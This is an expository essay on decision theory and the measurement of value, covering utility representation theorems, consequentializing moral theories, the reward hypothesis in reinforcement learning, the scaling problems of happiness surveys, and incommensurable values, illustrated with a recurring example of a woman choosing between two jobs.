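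Describing the options more fully can also remove apparent violations of transitivity. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. But when offered the two apples, she takes the small one and leaves the big one for her host. Her choices are circular if the options are just pieces of fruit, but not if "taking the big apple and leaving my host the small one" counts as a separate option.

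*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) reconstructs an argument in which the philosopher John Broome asked where this would end. Broome's character Maurice prefers staying home to going to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. He explains that staying home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. He therefore counts staying home as two options, "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of mountains", and can rank all four options from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of mountains.

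Maurice's explanation may be sincere, but he didn't need one, because we could describe every outcome by the choice in which it came up, so that no outcome appeared in two choices. Transitivity and independence connect choices through the outcomes they share. If choices shared no outcomes, no set of them could violate either axiom, and we would learn nothing about someone from the fact that her choices satisfied both.

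Broome suggests two remedies. One is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to allow any distinction but require people to be indifferent between outcomes when it would be irrational to prefer either. Both remedies depend on a judgement about what it is reasonable to care about. Broome thinks this refutes the view, inspired by David Hume, that rationality only requires a person's preferences to be consistent with each other.

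James Dreier, another philosopher, tries to save that view by asking whether Maurice would rather stay home, having turned down Rome, than go mountaineering. If he would, the distinction matters to him. If he simply failed to notice that his preferences were circular, they are irrational. Mamou replies with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for a different reason. She loves skiing and Rome, but being in Rome when she could have stayed home makes her homesick. She may well prefer the mountains to staying home having turned down Rome, so she fails Dreier's test, though her preferences seem just as reasonable as Maurice's. Mamou concludes that decision theory assumes we already have a description of everything relevant to the person, and that we need a separate theory of how people represent their options.

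These philosophers are mostly arguing about rationality. Someone who only wants to describe Ana can more easily ask her which differences matter to her and treat her answer as evidence, though not proof. They do have to ask, because the theorems apply only once somebody has decided when two outcomes count as the same. Describing outcomes more finely also creates a problem, because the four axioms cover every lottery over the listed outcomes. Maurice would need a preference between "home instead of Rome" and mountaineering, a choice he could never face.

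### What the number measures

Suppose Ana satisfies all four axioms and we have agreed on how to describe her options. What does the 0.7 measure?

One answer is that the number only summarises Ana's preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern leaned this way. They wrote that they had practically defined utility as the thing for which calculating expectations is legitimate. On this view, nursing has a utility of 0.7 *because* Ana is indifferent between nursing and the gamble, so the number can't explain her indifference. The other answer is that she wants each job to some degree, and the standard gamble measures that degree as a thermometer measures temperature. Decision theorists are similarly divided. According to *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, the standard theory starts from rational preference and constructs utility from it, while naive versions start with utility. The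 paper defends a version of the naive theory.

The theorem doesn't settle which answer is right. Suppose Ana's wants do have strengths, which are 1 for the cello, 0.49 for nursing and 0 for no job. Suppose also that she is cautious and ranks gambles by averaging the square roots of these strengths. She still satisfies every axiom, and because the square root of 0.49 is 0.7, she is indifferent exactly where she was before. The standard gamble still gives 0.7, although she wants nursing only about half as much as the cello. A less cautious Ana whose want for nursing had a strength of 0.7 would make the same choices. To tell the two cases apart, we would need evidence other than her preferences among gambles, or a reason to think that caution is part of how much she wants something.

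Meacham and Weisberg argue that, in general, someone can be represented as maximising expected utility without actually doing so. They note that a cash machine can be represented as a tireless human bank teller, but it isn't one. In their main example, Sherlock Holmes is an expected utility maximiser until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty. His preferences, which guide his actions, stay the same. He now strongly desires to put Irene Adler in danger, but he still acts to keep her safe. The representation theorem assigns him the same utilities as before, so they no longer describe what he wants.

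A natural objection is that nobody could be in this state, because desires and preferences are too closely connected. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this connection is an extra assumption, which does not follow from the theorem. If it is an empirical assumption, the evidence is against it, since people violate the axioms and are moved by habits and impulses as well as by what they want. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries, for example, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. If it is a definition, so that "utility" just means whatever numbers fit someone's preferences, anyone with utilities maximises them automatically. That claim cannot be refuted, but it gives no information about desire in the ordinary sense.

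A defender of the theory can say that the smoker's craving raised the utility of smoking for the evening, so she maximised expected utility when she lit up. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey treated such cases as a conflict between levels of preference, in which a dieter prefers the treat but also prefers not to have that preference. Meacham and Weisberg object that the dieter then does nothing open to criticism, because he has chosen what he most prefers and is only unlucky to prefer it, yet people who give in to temptation usually think they did something wrong.

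These issues matter a great deal to anyone who adds up utilities to decide what would be good for people, because the total may depend on which people dislike taking risks as well as on what each person wants. They matter little to an economist who uses utilities only to predict choices.

### Moral outlooks that fit a ranking

Some human values are rules, such as never breaking a promise. It isn't obvious that a ranking of outcomes can represent a rule, but philosophers try to do this with a method called consequentializing. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if its outcome is the best available. To consequentialize another moral theory, we build whatever it treats as relevant to right and wrong into the ranking of outcomes. If the theory forbids breaking promises, we count a broken promise as a bad outcome. Portmore (2007) argues in *Consequentializing moral theories*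 that any plausible moral theory can be treated this way.

In *Consequentialize This*, Campbell Brown (2011) proves that a moral theory's verdicts come from maximising a single complete ranking of possible worlds exactly when the theory meets three conditions. For each condition, he finds familiar theories that fail it, so not every moral theory can be represented by such a ranking.

Agent neutrality requires that if two people face the same set of possible worlds, the same ones are right for both to choose. A theory on which each person must avoid violating rights herself fails this condition. Under such a theory, you must not kill one innocent person even to stop someone else from killing two. And if you and I each had to choose between a world in which only you violate a right and a world in which only I do, you would have to choose the second and I would have to choose the first.

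Brown's next condition is that there are no moral dilemmas, meaning that at least one available act is always right. A theory fails this condition if it absolutely forbids violating any right and recognises so many rights that people sometimes can't avoid violating one.

Brown calls the last condition dominance. If x is right and y is wrong in one situation, y can't be right in any other situation where x is available. A theory that permits any act producing at least 80 per cent of the greatest well-being available violates this condition. When the options produce 100, 80 and 120 units, the cut-off is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. When the options produce 100, 80 and 60, the cut-off is 80, so 100 and 80 are both right. To match both verdicts, a ranking would have to put 100 both above 80 and level with it.

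A modeller can accommodate the failure of agent neutrality. If Ana thinks she has a duty to her own parents that a stranger doesn't have, we can give her one ranking and the stranger another. Brown objects that this leaves no single good that everyone ought to maximise, but a model of one person's values doesn't need one. Failures of the other two conditions are more serious, because they can occur within one person's outlook. If Ana thinks that either job would wrong somebody, no ranking of the jobs can reproduce her view, because a complete ranking of a finite list always has something at the top. If she is content with any job that is good enough compared with the best on offer, an unrelated offer can change her verdict on a job. We could relabel the outcomes to include what else was on offer, but this brings back the problem of free redescription.

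Even a ranking that reproduces every verdict may leave out the reasons. Suppose one person keeps promises because she has given her word, and another because she wants the world to contain fewer broken promises. They may act identically all their lives, but most of us would still say they value different things. Brown deliberately ignores reasons to make things as easy as possible for consequentialists. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) makes the bolder claim that even standard theories such as Kant's ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics can't be consequentialized. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* considers it more important to ask whether we should consequentialize a theory when we can.

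### The reward hypothesis

Computer scientists have proposed a stronger version of the idea that one number can represent what someone wants. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal called reward. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected total reward. This is stronger because a utility function may score a whole life at once, while the hypothesis requires that score to be a sum of rewards received along the way.

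Bowling and colleagues asked exactly what must be true of goals for the hypothesis to hold. They represent a goal as a preference relation over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and lotteries between histories. If the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history h has a utility u(h). The reward for each new experience can then be defined as the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. These rewards sum to the total change in utility, but calculating them may require remembering the entire history.

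In practice, researchers usually want a reward that depends only on the latest experience, which they call a Markov reward. Bowling and colleagues prove that one exists exactly when the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take an experience t and two possible continuations, A and B. The axiom requires that putting t in front of both continuations multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed number γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on t. The utility of a history then breaks down step by step:

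u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for t, and γ(t) sets how much the future counts after it.

Ordinary wishes can violate this axiom. Suppose Ana has two summers free and wants to spend one on tour (T) and the other with her parents (P), in either order. She prefers T then P to T then T. Both start with the reward for T, so the second summer must make the difference, and u(P) must be greater than u(T). But she also prefers P then T to P then P, so by the same reasoning u(T) must be greater than u(P). Separate rewards for each summer cannot express her wish, because the value of the second summer depends on the first. The usual solution is to include enough of the past in the description of the present, so that "touring after a summer with her parents" counts as a separate experience. This works here, but it requires another finer description.

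Goals with a minimum requirement can violate independence. Suppose Ana wants to play as many concerts as possible, provided she can expect to spend at least 30 days a year with her parents. Plan A gives her 20 concerts and 40 days with them. Plan B gives her 60 concerts but only 20 days, so she prefers plan A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether she follows her chosen plan or spends the year at home, with no concerts and 60 days with her parents. Plan A then gives her an average of 10 concerts and 50 days, and plan B an average of 30 concerts and 40 days. Both meet the requirement, so she now prefers plan B. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that goals with such constraints don't always fit their axioms.

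Bowling and colleagues assume that two ways of behaving are equally good if they lead to the same histories with the same probabilities. This assumption excludes another kind of value before the axioms apply. Someone may want to be the kind of person who would go home if her parents fell ill, even if they never fall ill. If the parents are certain to stay healthy, a loyal daughter and a disloyal one can have identical histories, and no reward defined on those histories can favour the loyal one.

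Bowling and colleagues also consider the objection that psychologists have shown people to be irrational. They answer that having a goal is different from pursuing it well, so a person who chooses inconsistently may still have a goal that satisfies the axioms. This is a fair answer, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test on people, because we usually learn about their goals from what they choose and say.

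Their result has not persuaded everyone to describe goals as rewards. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that the theorem also depends on the assumptions linking rewards to preferences, and calls for fuller study of the alternatives. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that accepting the hypothesis means excluding goals that are incomparable or incommensurable, and recommends staying open to other ways of describing an agent's goals.

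## Whether desire and happiness come in amounts

Suppose Ana says she wants the cello post twice as much as the nursing job. Her friends will understand her, but she may not have stated a fact. The utilities that economists derive from gambles can't be used to confirm it, because their zero point is arbitrary and they may reflect her caution as well as her wants. Her statement is true only if something about the desires themselves makes one twice as strong as the other. The same question arises about happiness, where there is far more evidence.

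### From moral algebra to a pleasure meter

Philosophers were putting feelings into equations long before anyone had tried to measure them. In 1725 Francis Hutcheson published formulas for virtue in his *Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue*. One was M = B × A, where M is the good a person produces, B is her benevolence and A is her ability. So B = M/A, which means that if two people do equal good, the less able one has shown more benevolence. This fits how many people think about a small gift from a poor donor. But calculating B requires a unit of benevolence, and Hutcheson had none. He dropped the formulas from a later edition. In 1748 Thomas Reid objected in *An Essay on Quantity* that we can't measure virtue by our affections until we have an exact measure of the affections.

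In 1789, Jeremy Bentham proposed that a pleasure's value to one person depends on its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it will come. He added its fecundity (the chance that more pleasures will follow), its purity (the chance that pains won't follow) and its extent (the number of people it affects). He said a legislator should add up the pleasures and subtract the pains. Clocks measure duration and a census gives the extent, but no instrument measures intensity. Bentham also had doubts about adding different people's happiness. In a manuscript he compared it to adding 20 apples to 20 pears, though he thought political reasoning couldn't proceed without it.

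In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter" that would continuously record the intensity of a person's pleasure. The area under the curve would be her total happiness over the period. His unit was the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. This idea came from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, whose founder, Gustav Fechner, had treated just noticeable differences in sensation as equal steps. But two steps can be equally hard to notice without being equally large. Edgeworth accepted that he could not prove that his units were equal, and compared the assumption to treating indistinguishable cases as equally likely when calculating probabilities.

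Most economists eventually stopped looking for a unit of desire or happiness. After Pareto, they found they could explain demand for goods using only the order of people's preferences, and in 1932 Lionel Robbins argued that they had no scientific way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. According to Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*, economists effectively gave up on measuring feelings and regained interest only in the 1970s. However, economists can explain prices without measuring amounts of desire, even if desire does come in amounts.

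### Whether a feeling has parts

If we lay a two-metre rod end to end with a three-metre rod, we get a length of five metres. "Five metres" has a clear meaning because the longer length contains the shorter ones as parts. We can't join two desires in this way, so amounts of desire can't get their meaning as lengths do.

Immanuel Kant made a similar point in 1786, when he argued that psychology could never be a natural science in the strict sense. We can separate the contents of our inner life in thought, he wrote, but we can't keep them apart and recombine them at will. But he did not deny that feelings can be stronger or weaker. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* he held that every sensation has a degree, which could diminish gradually to nothing, even though the sensation is not made up of smaller sensations.

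The physiologist Johannes von Kries attacked Fechner on these grounds in 1882. If someone replaces a two-pound weight on your skin with a three-pound one, and later replaces a ten-pound weight with a fifteen-pound one, the pressure feels stronger each time. But von Kries saw no sense in asking whether the two increases in sensation were equal, because they are different experiences at different places in the series, and neither contains a copy of the other. He thought we could call them equal only by convention.

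The psychologist Joel Michell makes a more limited charge, which is harder to answer. He thinks an attribute such as intelligence or satisfaction might be a quantity, but that this is an empirical hypothesis, which psychologists have mostly assumed without testing. He thinks Stevens made it easier to skip the test by defining measurement as assigning numerals according to a rule. On that definition, a researcher who numbers the boxes on a questionnaire has already measured something and doesn't need to test whether the attribute is a quantity. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), Michell argues that psychologists have neglected the hypothesis and disguised the neglect.

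Von Kries's argument, taken alone, would also rule out temperature as a quantity, since two buckets of water at 30 degrees don't make one bucket at 60. Physicists found good reasons to think temperature is a quantity without needing to add temperatures, so perhaps psychologists don't need to add desires either.

### Comparing gaps instead of adding feelings

Measurement theorists have worked out what could replace addition. In *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky start from judgments about gaps. Here ab ≽ cd means that the gap from b up to a is at least as great as the gap from d up to c. Their axioms are roughly as follows.

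- Any two steps can be compared, and the comparisons are transitive.
- Reversing two steps reverses the comparison. If ab ≽ cd, then dc ≽ ba.
- Larger steps make a larger total. If ab ≽ a′b′ and bc ≽ b′c′, then ac ≽ a′c′.
- If one upward step is at least as great as another, some option marks off a step of the smaller size inside the larger one, starting from either end.
- Equal upward steps, repeated often enough, will eventually pass any option.

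They prove that if someone's judgments satisfy these axioms, we can give each option a number φ so that

ab ≽ cd if and only if φ(a) − φ(b) ≥ φ(c) − φ(d).

The numbers form an interval scale, like the utilities from gambles.

Suppose a series of jobs starts with no job and ends with the cello post, and Ana judges every step up to be equally great. The nursing job comes after 6 steps and the cello post 4 steps later. The gap between no job and nursing is therefore one and a half times the gap between nursing and the cello post. We obtained this ratio by counting equal steps, without combining any desires.

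We still can't say how many times as much Ana wants the cello post as nursing, because we started counting at "no job" only for convenience. A natural candidate for a meaningful zero is an outcome she neither wants nor is averse to. If she feels that way about having no job, she wants the cello post 10/6, or about 1.7, times as much as nursing. But if she dreads having no job, and the neutral point is 2 steps up, the figures become 8 and 4, and she wants the cello post twice as much. So "twice as much" could state a fact, provided that her gaps satisfy the axioms and her desires have a real neutral point.

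The third axiom is the easiest to test. Ana might attend to the music when she compares a with b, and b with c, but switch to thinking about pay when she compares a with c. Her judgments could then violate the axiom, and no set of numbers would fit them. People also make mistakes, and for a long time a single odd answer could seem to refute the whole hypothesis. Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, report that statisticians have now largely solved this problem with tests that allow for such mistakes.

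Passing this test would be good evidence, but not proof, that Ana's desires come in amounts. If she silently compared the jobs' salaries, her answers would satisfy every axiom, but we would learn nothing about her desires. Von Kries could also object that she invented the gaps to please the questioner. That becomes harder to believe as she makes more comparisons of more varied kinds, because invented answers would probably conflict somewhere. But the axioms require a dense supply of options, which Ana's two job offers don't provide.

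### Ethics with the quantities themselves

Even if well-being (called welfare in earlier sections) does come in amounts, the unit we measure it in can change which outcome is better under some ethical rules. Suppose a government counts each unit of a person's well-being fully up to 10 and by half after that, so that gains to badly off people count for more. In outcome X, two people have 17 and 0. In outcome Y, they have 7 and 6. X scores 10 + 3.5 = 13.5 and Y scores 13, so X ranks higher. Halving the unit doubles every number without changing anyone's life. With the cutoff still at 10, X becomes 34 and 0 and scores 22, while Y becomes 14 and 12 and scores 23, so Y ranks higher.

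Theorists often respond by requiring a moral ranking to stay the same when we change the unit, which would exclude this rule. In *Ethics Without Numbers* (2024), the philosopher Jacob Nebel proposes that we replace the numbers with the properties they represent. Moral principles would then apply directly to amounts of well-being, just as a speed limit applies to a speed, whether we write it as 50 kilometres per hour or 31 miles per hour. On this approach, the government's threshold is an amount of well-being, which is 10 in the old unit and 20 in the new one. X then scores 27 and Y scores 26, so X again ranks higher.

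Nebel's framework also distinguishes between changing the unit of well-being and making everyone twice as well off. Either could double everyone's number, so a theory that uses only the numbers has to treat them alike, even though someone might reasonably think that the second matters. The framework can't establish that well-being has the structure a given principle needs, but it does show that the objection "people are not numbers" is beside the point. Someone who rejects the government's calculation has to deny that well-being comes in amounts of the right kind, or object to what the government does with those amounts.

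### What a survey average can hide

Happiness surveys rarely ask people to compare the differences between levels of happiness. The General Social Survey in the United States asks people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy, and researchers assign numbers to the answers. Newspapers and journals report comparisons that require more than a ranking. Pedersen and colleagues criticise a claim that people in lower-income countries who received $10,000 gained "three times more happiness" than recipients in richer ones. They object that this presupposes a ratio scale. An interval scale would be enough, because a gain is a difference, and ratios between differences are meaningful on an interval scale. But they also find no evidence that the many existing measures of happiness agree even on those ratios.

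Even a comparison of two averages can depend on the scale. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, show how. Suppose happiness in group A follows a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, while group B has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 1. Group A is happier on average. Now replace each person's number h with e^h. This keeps everybody in the same order, so if the numbers express only order, it loses nothing. The new numbers follow a log-normal distribution, whose mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), where μ and σ are the old mean and standard deviation. So the averages are

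A: e^(1 + 0.125) ≈ 3.1

B: e^(0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 3.7.

Group B is now happier on average because the new scale stretches the gaps between high levels, and B has more people at very high levels since its happiness is more spread out. A gentler stretch can also reverse the ranking. If we use e^(ch), the averages are equal when c = 2(1 − 0.8)/(1² − 0.5²), or about 0.53, and B leads for any larger c. If the group with the higher average had also been more varied, we could have reversed the ranking by stretching the bottom of the scale. The ranking holds on every scale in this family only if the two standard deviations are exactly equal, which no test on a sample can prove.

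The median person in A remains happier than the median person in B on every such scale, because the median depends only on order. But a government that wants to maximise total happiness needs the averages.

Bond and Lang find that without assuming bell curves, we can rank group A above group B on a three-answer question only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and the share of A giving the highest answer is at least the share of B giving the middle one. Real groups almost never meet this condition. In the empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) examine nine well-known areas of happiness research, including the effects of marriage, disability and age, and find none that meets it.

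One of the nine is the Easterlin paradox, the finding that national happiness does not always rise as a country gets richer. If happiness follows a bell curve each year, average happiness in American data from 1973 to 2006 falls slightly as income per head rises. Bond and Lang reverse this with a scale that stretches the bottom, at a c of about 0.68. The positive relationship doesn't become statistically significant, even at the 10 per cent level, until the stretch is much stronger, at a c of 1.87.

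Wherever the data allowed, they also tested the assumption that different groups use the answers in the same way, and rejected it every time. If men call themselves "very happy" at a lower level of happiness than women do, we can't compare their averages, even if the steps between answers are equal.

### Feelings that predict actions

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, defend the surveys. They agree that "8 out of 10" is a made-up number with no unit, so they ask whether it predicts what people do. They used about 700,000 observations over four decades from surveys in Britain, Germany and Australia that follow the same people every year and ask how satisfied they are with their home, partner, job or health. They then checked who had moved, separated, changed jobs or gone into hospital by the following year.

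In 9 of the 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted these events better than a set of economic and social facts, including income, education, marital status and number of children. The margins were mostly small. For German housing, the satisfaction model explained 9.1 per cent of the variation, against 8.9 per cent for the facts. The facts did better for Australian housing and for hospital visits in two of the countries. They did not include objective health, because Kaiser and Oswald had no comparable data on it. Still, a single score did about as well as a long list of circumstances, so the scores are not random.

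Kaiser and Oswald also found that each extra point of satisfaction lowered the chance of leaving by roughly the same amount. People who rated their job 6 out of 7 had a 10 per cent chance of quitting, according to Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive*. They take this nearly linear relationship as a sign that people have some reliable inner scale, though they say nobody knows how it works.

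The straight line is weaker evidence than it looks. Three workers might have true satisfaction levels of 1, 4 and 9 but report the square roots, 1, 2 and 3. If their chances of quitting are 30, 20 and 10 per cent, quitting falls in a straight line with each reported point, even though the true gaps are 3 and 5. The line shows that the points are evenly spaced only if quitting falls evenly with true satisfaction, and we can't check that without already being able to measure true satisfaction.

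Pedersen and colleagues go further and argue that predicting something is different from measuring it. The number of Beach Boys records someone has bought would predict arthritis, because fans of the band tend to be old, but it doesn't measure health. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Kaiser and Oswald, since a question about job satisfaction at least asks about the thing that is supposed to make people quit. But it shows why good predictions alone can't establish the spacing.

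### How uneven the steps are

Bond and Lang allow any change of scale that keeps the order, however extreme. *A Happy Probability* (2024) suggests that "ordinal or cardinal?" is too narrow a question, and that we should ask how close to equal the steps between people's answers are. Kaiser and Lepinteur try to measure this in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025, revised June 2026).

They define a number C as the standard deviation of the step sizes on a scale divided by the largest standard deviation possible. C is 0 when all the steps are equal, and 1 when a single step covers the whole range and the others are zero. For example, relabelling a seven-point scale as 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8, 9, as we did earlier with Ana's job ratings, gives a C of exactly 0.25.

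In April 2026, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and then to arrange the numbers on a line. With 0 and 10 fixed at the ends, people dragged the numbers in between until the distances matched what they had meant. The sliders started in random positions to avoid suggesting an answer. The average C was about 0.17 after the researchers excluded people who failed their checks and corrected for lack of effort. Around a third of respondents said they had wanted equal steps, and very few had a C above 0.5. C was similar, at about 0.14, when people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then stated it in ordinary units. People may not know how they use a scale, and they may not rate happiness the way they rate height, so the agreement between the two methods is more convincing than either result alone.

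Kaiser and Lepinteur then re-ran 1,610 regressions from 73 papers on well-being published in leading economics journals between 2010 and 2025. For each of 28,522 estimates, they calculated the smallest departure from equal steps that would overturn it. They treat a C of up to about 0.20 as plausible.

| What changes | With plausible steps | With any steps that keep the order |
|---|---|---|
| An estimate changes sign | About 25% | About 60% |
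| A significant main result loses significance | About 15% | About 24% |
| A non-significant main result becomes significant | About 30% | About 60% |
| Average effect of unemployment, as a multiple of the effect of log income | −2 to −5 | −1 to −10 |

The first row makes the literature look worse than it is, because 81 per cent of the estimates are for background variables that the original papers never printed. Plausible spacings of the scale reversed almost none of the main findings that were significant at the 5 per cent level. Some findings can't be reversed by any spacing. For example, if unemployed people are more likely than others to score 0, more likely to score 1 or less, and so on up the scale, they come out less satisfied however the points are spaced.

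This seems to contradict Bond and Lang, who say that no result is irreversible. They reach a different conclusion because they also worry that people who answer seven in one group might be happier than people who answer seven in another. Kaiser and Lepinteur compared ordinary answers with answers on a continuous scale and found that this made little difference.

The last row of the table gives more reason to doubt that surveys can measure amounts. In American data with over 1.2 million observations, if the steps are equal, someone on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 a year to make up for being unemployed. With a C of 0.20, the figure could be from $186,000 to $312,000. The surveys are therefore much better evidence that unemployment makes people less satisfied than of how much money would make up for it.

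Ana's ratings are at least as fragile. The relabelling that put the nursing job ahead had a C of 0.25, but a C just over 0.08 would have been enough to put it ahead if the lower steps were the wider ones. That lower figure is less than half the unevenness of the average respondent.

### A measure for a purpose

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova doubts that we should look for one all-purpose measure of well-being. In *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017), she argues that what "doing well" means depends on who is asking and why. A nurse who asks Ana how she is doing after an operation wants to know about pain and sleep. An old friend who asks the same question over dinner might want to know whether she regrets giving up the orchestra, and would need a different answer. Alexandrova therefore thinks scientists need theories for particular groups and situations, and that a measure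 is legitimate only relative to one of these theories. Her account of child well-being, for instance, includes developing the abilities a child will need later and living in ways suited to childhood, with curiosity and a sense of security. A life-satisfaction scale designed for adults would miss much of this.

She also criticizes how psychologists validate their questionnaires. They usually check that the answers correlate with each other and with related measures. In *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (2016), Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron complain that this lets psychologists avoid asking what well-being is. A questionnaire could pass these checks and still leave out something that matters to the people who fill it in.

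Philosophers who want a general theory can reply that the nurse and the friend are asking about different parts of one thing, how Ana's life is going, and that we need some idea of the whole to decide which parts matter. Officials might also choose whichever purpose suits the data they already have. Alexandrova can answer that officials should have to defend the purpose too, in public and in discussion with the people concerned.

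Her view changes how much evidence about amounts we need, though we still need some. A ministry that wants to know whether a training scheme leaves unemployed people more satisfied may need only the direction of the effect, which uneven steps in the scale seldom reverse when the evidence is strong. A court that wants to put a price on a lost job needs the size of the gaps, and a slight unevenness in how people use the scale can change the award by more than $100,000 a year.

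## Values that share no common measure

A court that puts a monetary value on a lost job assumes that work and money belong on one scale, even if it is unsure how far apart the steps of a satisfaction scale are. Some philosophers think no such common scale exists for many of the things people care about most. Others have hoped, at least since Plato, that we would live better if we measured everything good in the same way.

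### Plato's art of measurement

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates defends the odd claim that nobody knowingly takes the worse option. Most people think someone can know that an act is bad and do it anyway because pleasure overcomes her. A smoker might explain her smoking this way. Socrates replies that people call a pleasure bad only because it leads to greater pains or deprives them of greater pleasures. If so, being "overcome by pleasure" just means accepting a greater evil in exchange for a smaller good. Nobody would do that if they saw the size of each correctly, so the smoker must have misjudged them.

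Socrates compares her mistake to an error of eyesight. Things look bigger when they are close, so a few minutes of relief tonight can look bigger than an illness in twenty years. His remedy is an art of measurement, in which we weigh pleasures and pains, allow for how near or far off they are, and choose whichever side is heavier. He claims this art would save our lives.

In Nussbaum and Hursthouse's *Plato on Commensurability and Desire* (1984), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that if people really believed all values to be commensurable, their love, fear and grief would change as well as their choices. Suppose Ana saw her mother as a source of a certain quantity of value, the same value she gets in other quantities from music and money. Any other source of the same quantity would then do just as well. Ana could replace her mother as she could replace a lost banknote, and it isn't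 clear that what she felt for her mother before her death would still be love. Nussbaum warns that some innocent-looking proposals in ethics and social choice theory could lead, if people lived by them strictly, "to the end of human life as we currently know it".

This argument is about what a belief would do to us, and a belief can be both destructive and true. A follower of Socrates might even welcome the change, since people who grieved less would suffer less. We can also regret losing something while being sure that we chose the better option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* takes this point from the philosopher James Griffin and illustrates it with ice cream. Someone who clearly prefers two scoops of vanilla to one of chocolate may still miss the chocolate, because more vanilla doesn't replace it. So grief for an irreplaceable person doesn't show that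 we can't compare her with anything else.

Nussbaum also attacks a stronger claim than any economist needs. A utility function can assign 1 to the cello post and 0.7 to the nursing job without implying that the two jobs contain different amounts of one ingredient.

Plato may not have held the view either. Richardson (1990), in *Measurement, pleasure, and practical science in Plato's Protagoras*, argues that nothing in the dialogue, including Socrates's arguments, requires goods to be commensurable. Someone can believe that only pleasure is good and still deny that all pleasures share a unit. Richardson admits that he hasn't shown the idea to be absent from the dialogue, only that the usual reasons for finding it there are weak. Socrates's image of the scales is compatible with this reading, because a balance can show which of two stones is heavier without a unit of weight.

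### No common unit and no ranking

Philosophers use the words "incommensurable" and "incomparable" in several conflicting ways. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Incommensurable Values* (2007) usefully separates the two. It calls values, such as liberty and equality, incommensurable if we can't reduce them to a common measure, and options, such as two careers, incomparable if neither is at least as good as the other.

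We need both words because options can be comparable even when the values they involve are incommensurable. The side and the diagonal of a square share no unit, but the diagonal is obviously longer. Similarly, Ana may have no unit for measuring both art and loyalty and still be able to rank many jobs that offer different amounts of each. For example, she would take a good nursing job near her parents over playing the cello for tips in a bar that is about to close.

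Comparisons also have to be made in some respect. Ana can easily rank the two jobs by music alone or by help for her parents alone, but not overall. Philosophers exclude comparisons that make no sense, such as whether the number four is tastier than the colour blue.

### A slightly better nursing job

The best-known argument that some options really are incomparable starts with a small improvement to one of them. Suppose the hospital offers an extra $500 a year for the nursing job.

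1. Ana prefers neither the cello post nor the original nursing job.
2. She prefers nursing with the raise to nursing without it.
3. She does not prefer nursing with the raise to the cello post.
4. So she was not indifferent between the cello post and the original nursing job.

If she were indifferent between the two jobs, any improvement to one would make her prefer it, so an extra $500 would settle her choice. It would be strange for her to decide where to spend her life on that basis. But if she neither prefers one job nor is indifferent between them, her preferences are incomplete, and the theorems that derive a utility function from preferences don't apply to her.

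According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the decision theorist Leonard Savage hinted at this pattern in 1954, and Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. The philosopher Joseph Raz later applied it to the goodness of options rather than to preferences, using the example of choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist.

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. The cello post is better if the nursing salary is low enough, and nursing is better if it is high enough. Suppose that one dollar can never turn the worse of two such different careers into the better one. Then, as we raise the nursing salary dollar by dollar, we must reach a salary at which nursing is neither better nor worse than the cello. The jobs can't be equally good at that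 salary. If they were, nursing would be worse with 50 cents less and better with 50 cents more, so a one-dollar raise would turn the worse job into the better one, which contradicts the assumption.

Everything now depends on whether a dollar really can't tip the balance, or only seems unable to.

### Ignorance or vagueness

Perhaps Ana has a complete ranking but doesn't know what it is. One job would then be better for her, and the answer would change at a precise salary that she can't identify. This is plausible in her case, because she has never lived abroad or looked after a dying parent, so there must be a lot she doesn't know about what either is like.

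Chang replies with a case where ignorance is a less plausible explanation. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. You have both drinks in front of you, and you are the authority on what tastes better to you, so it is unclear what fact you could be missing. The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that the memory of the coffee fades while you drink the tea, as he had found with whiskies. Chang responds by replacing the drinks with two dresses hanging side by side.

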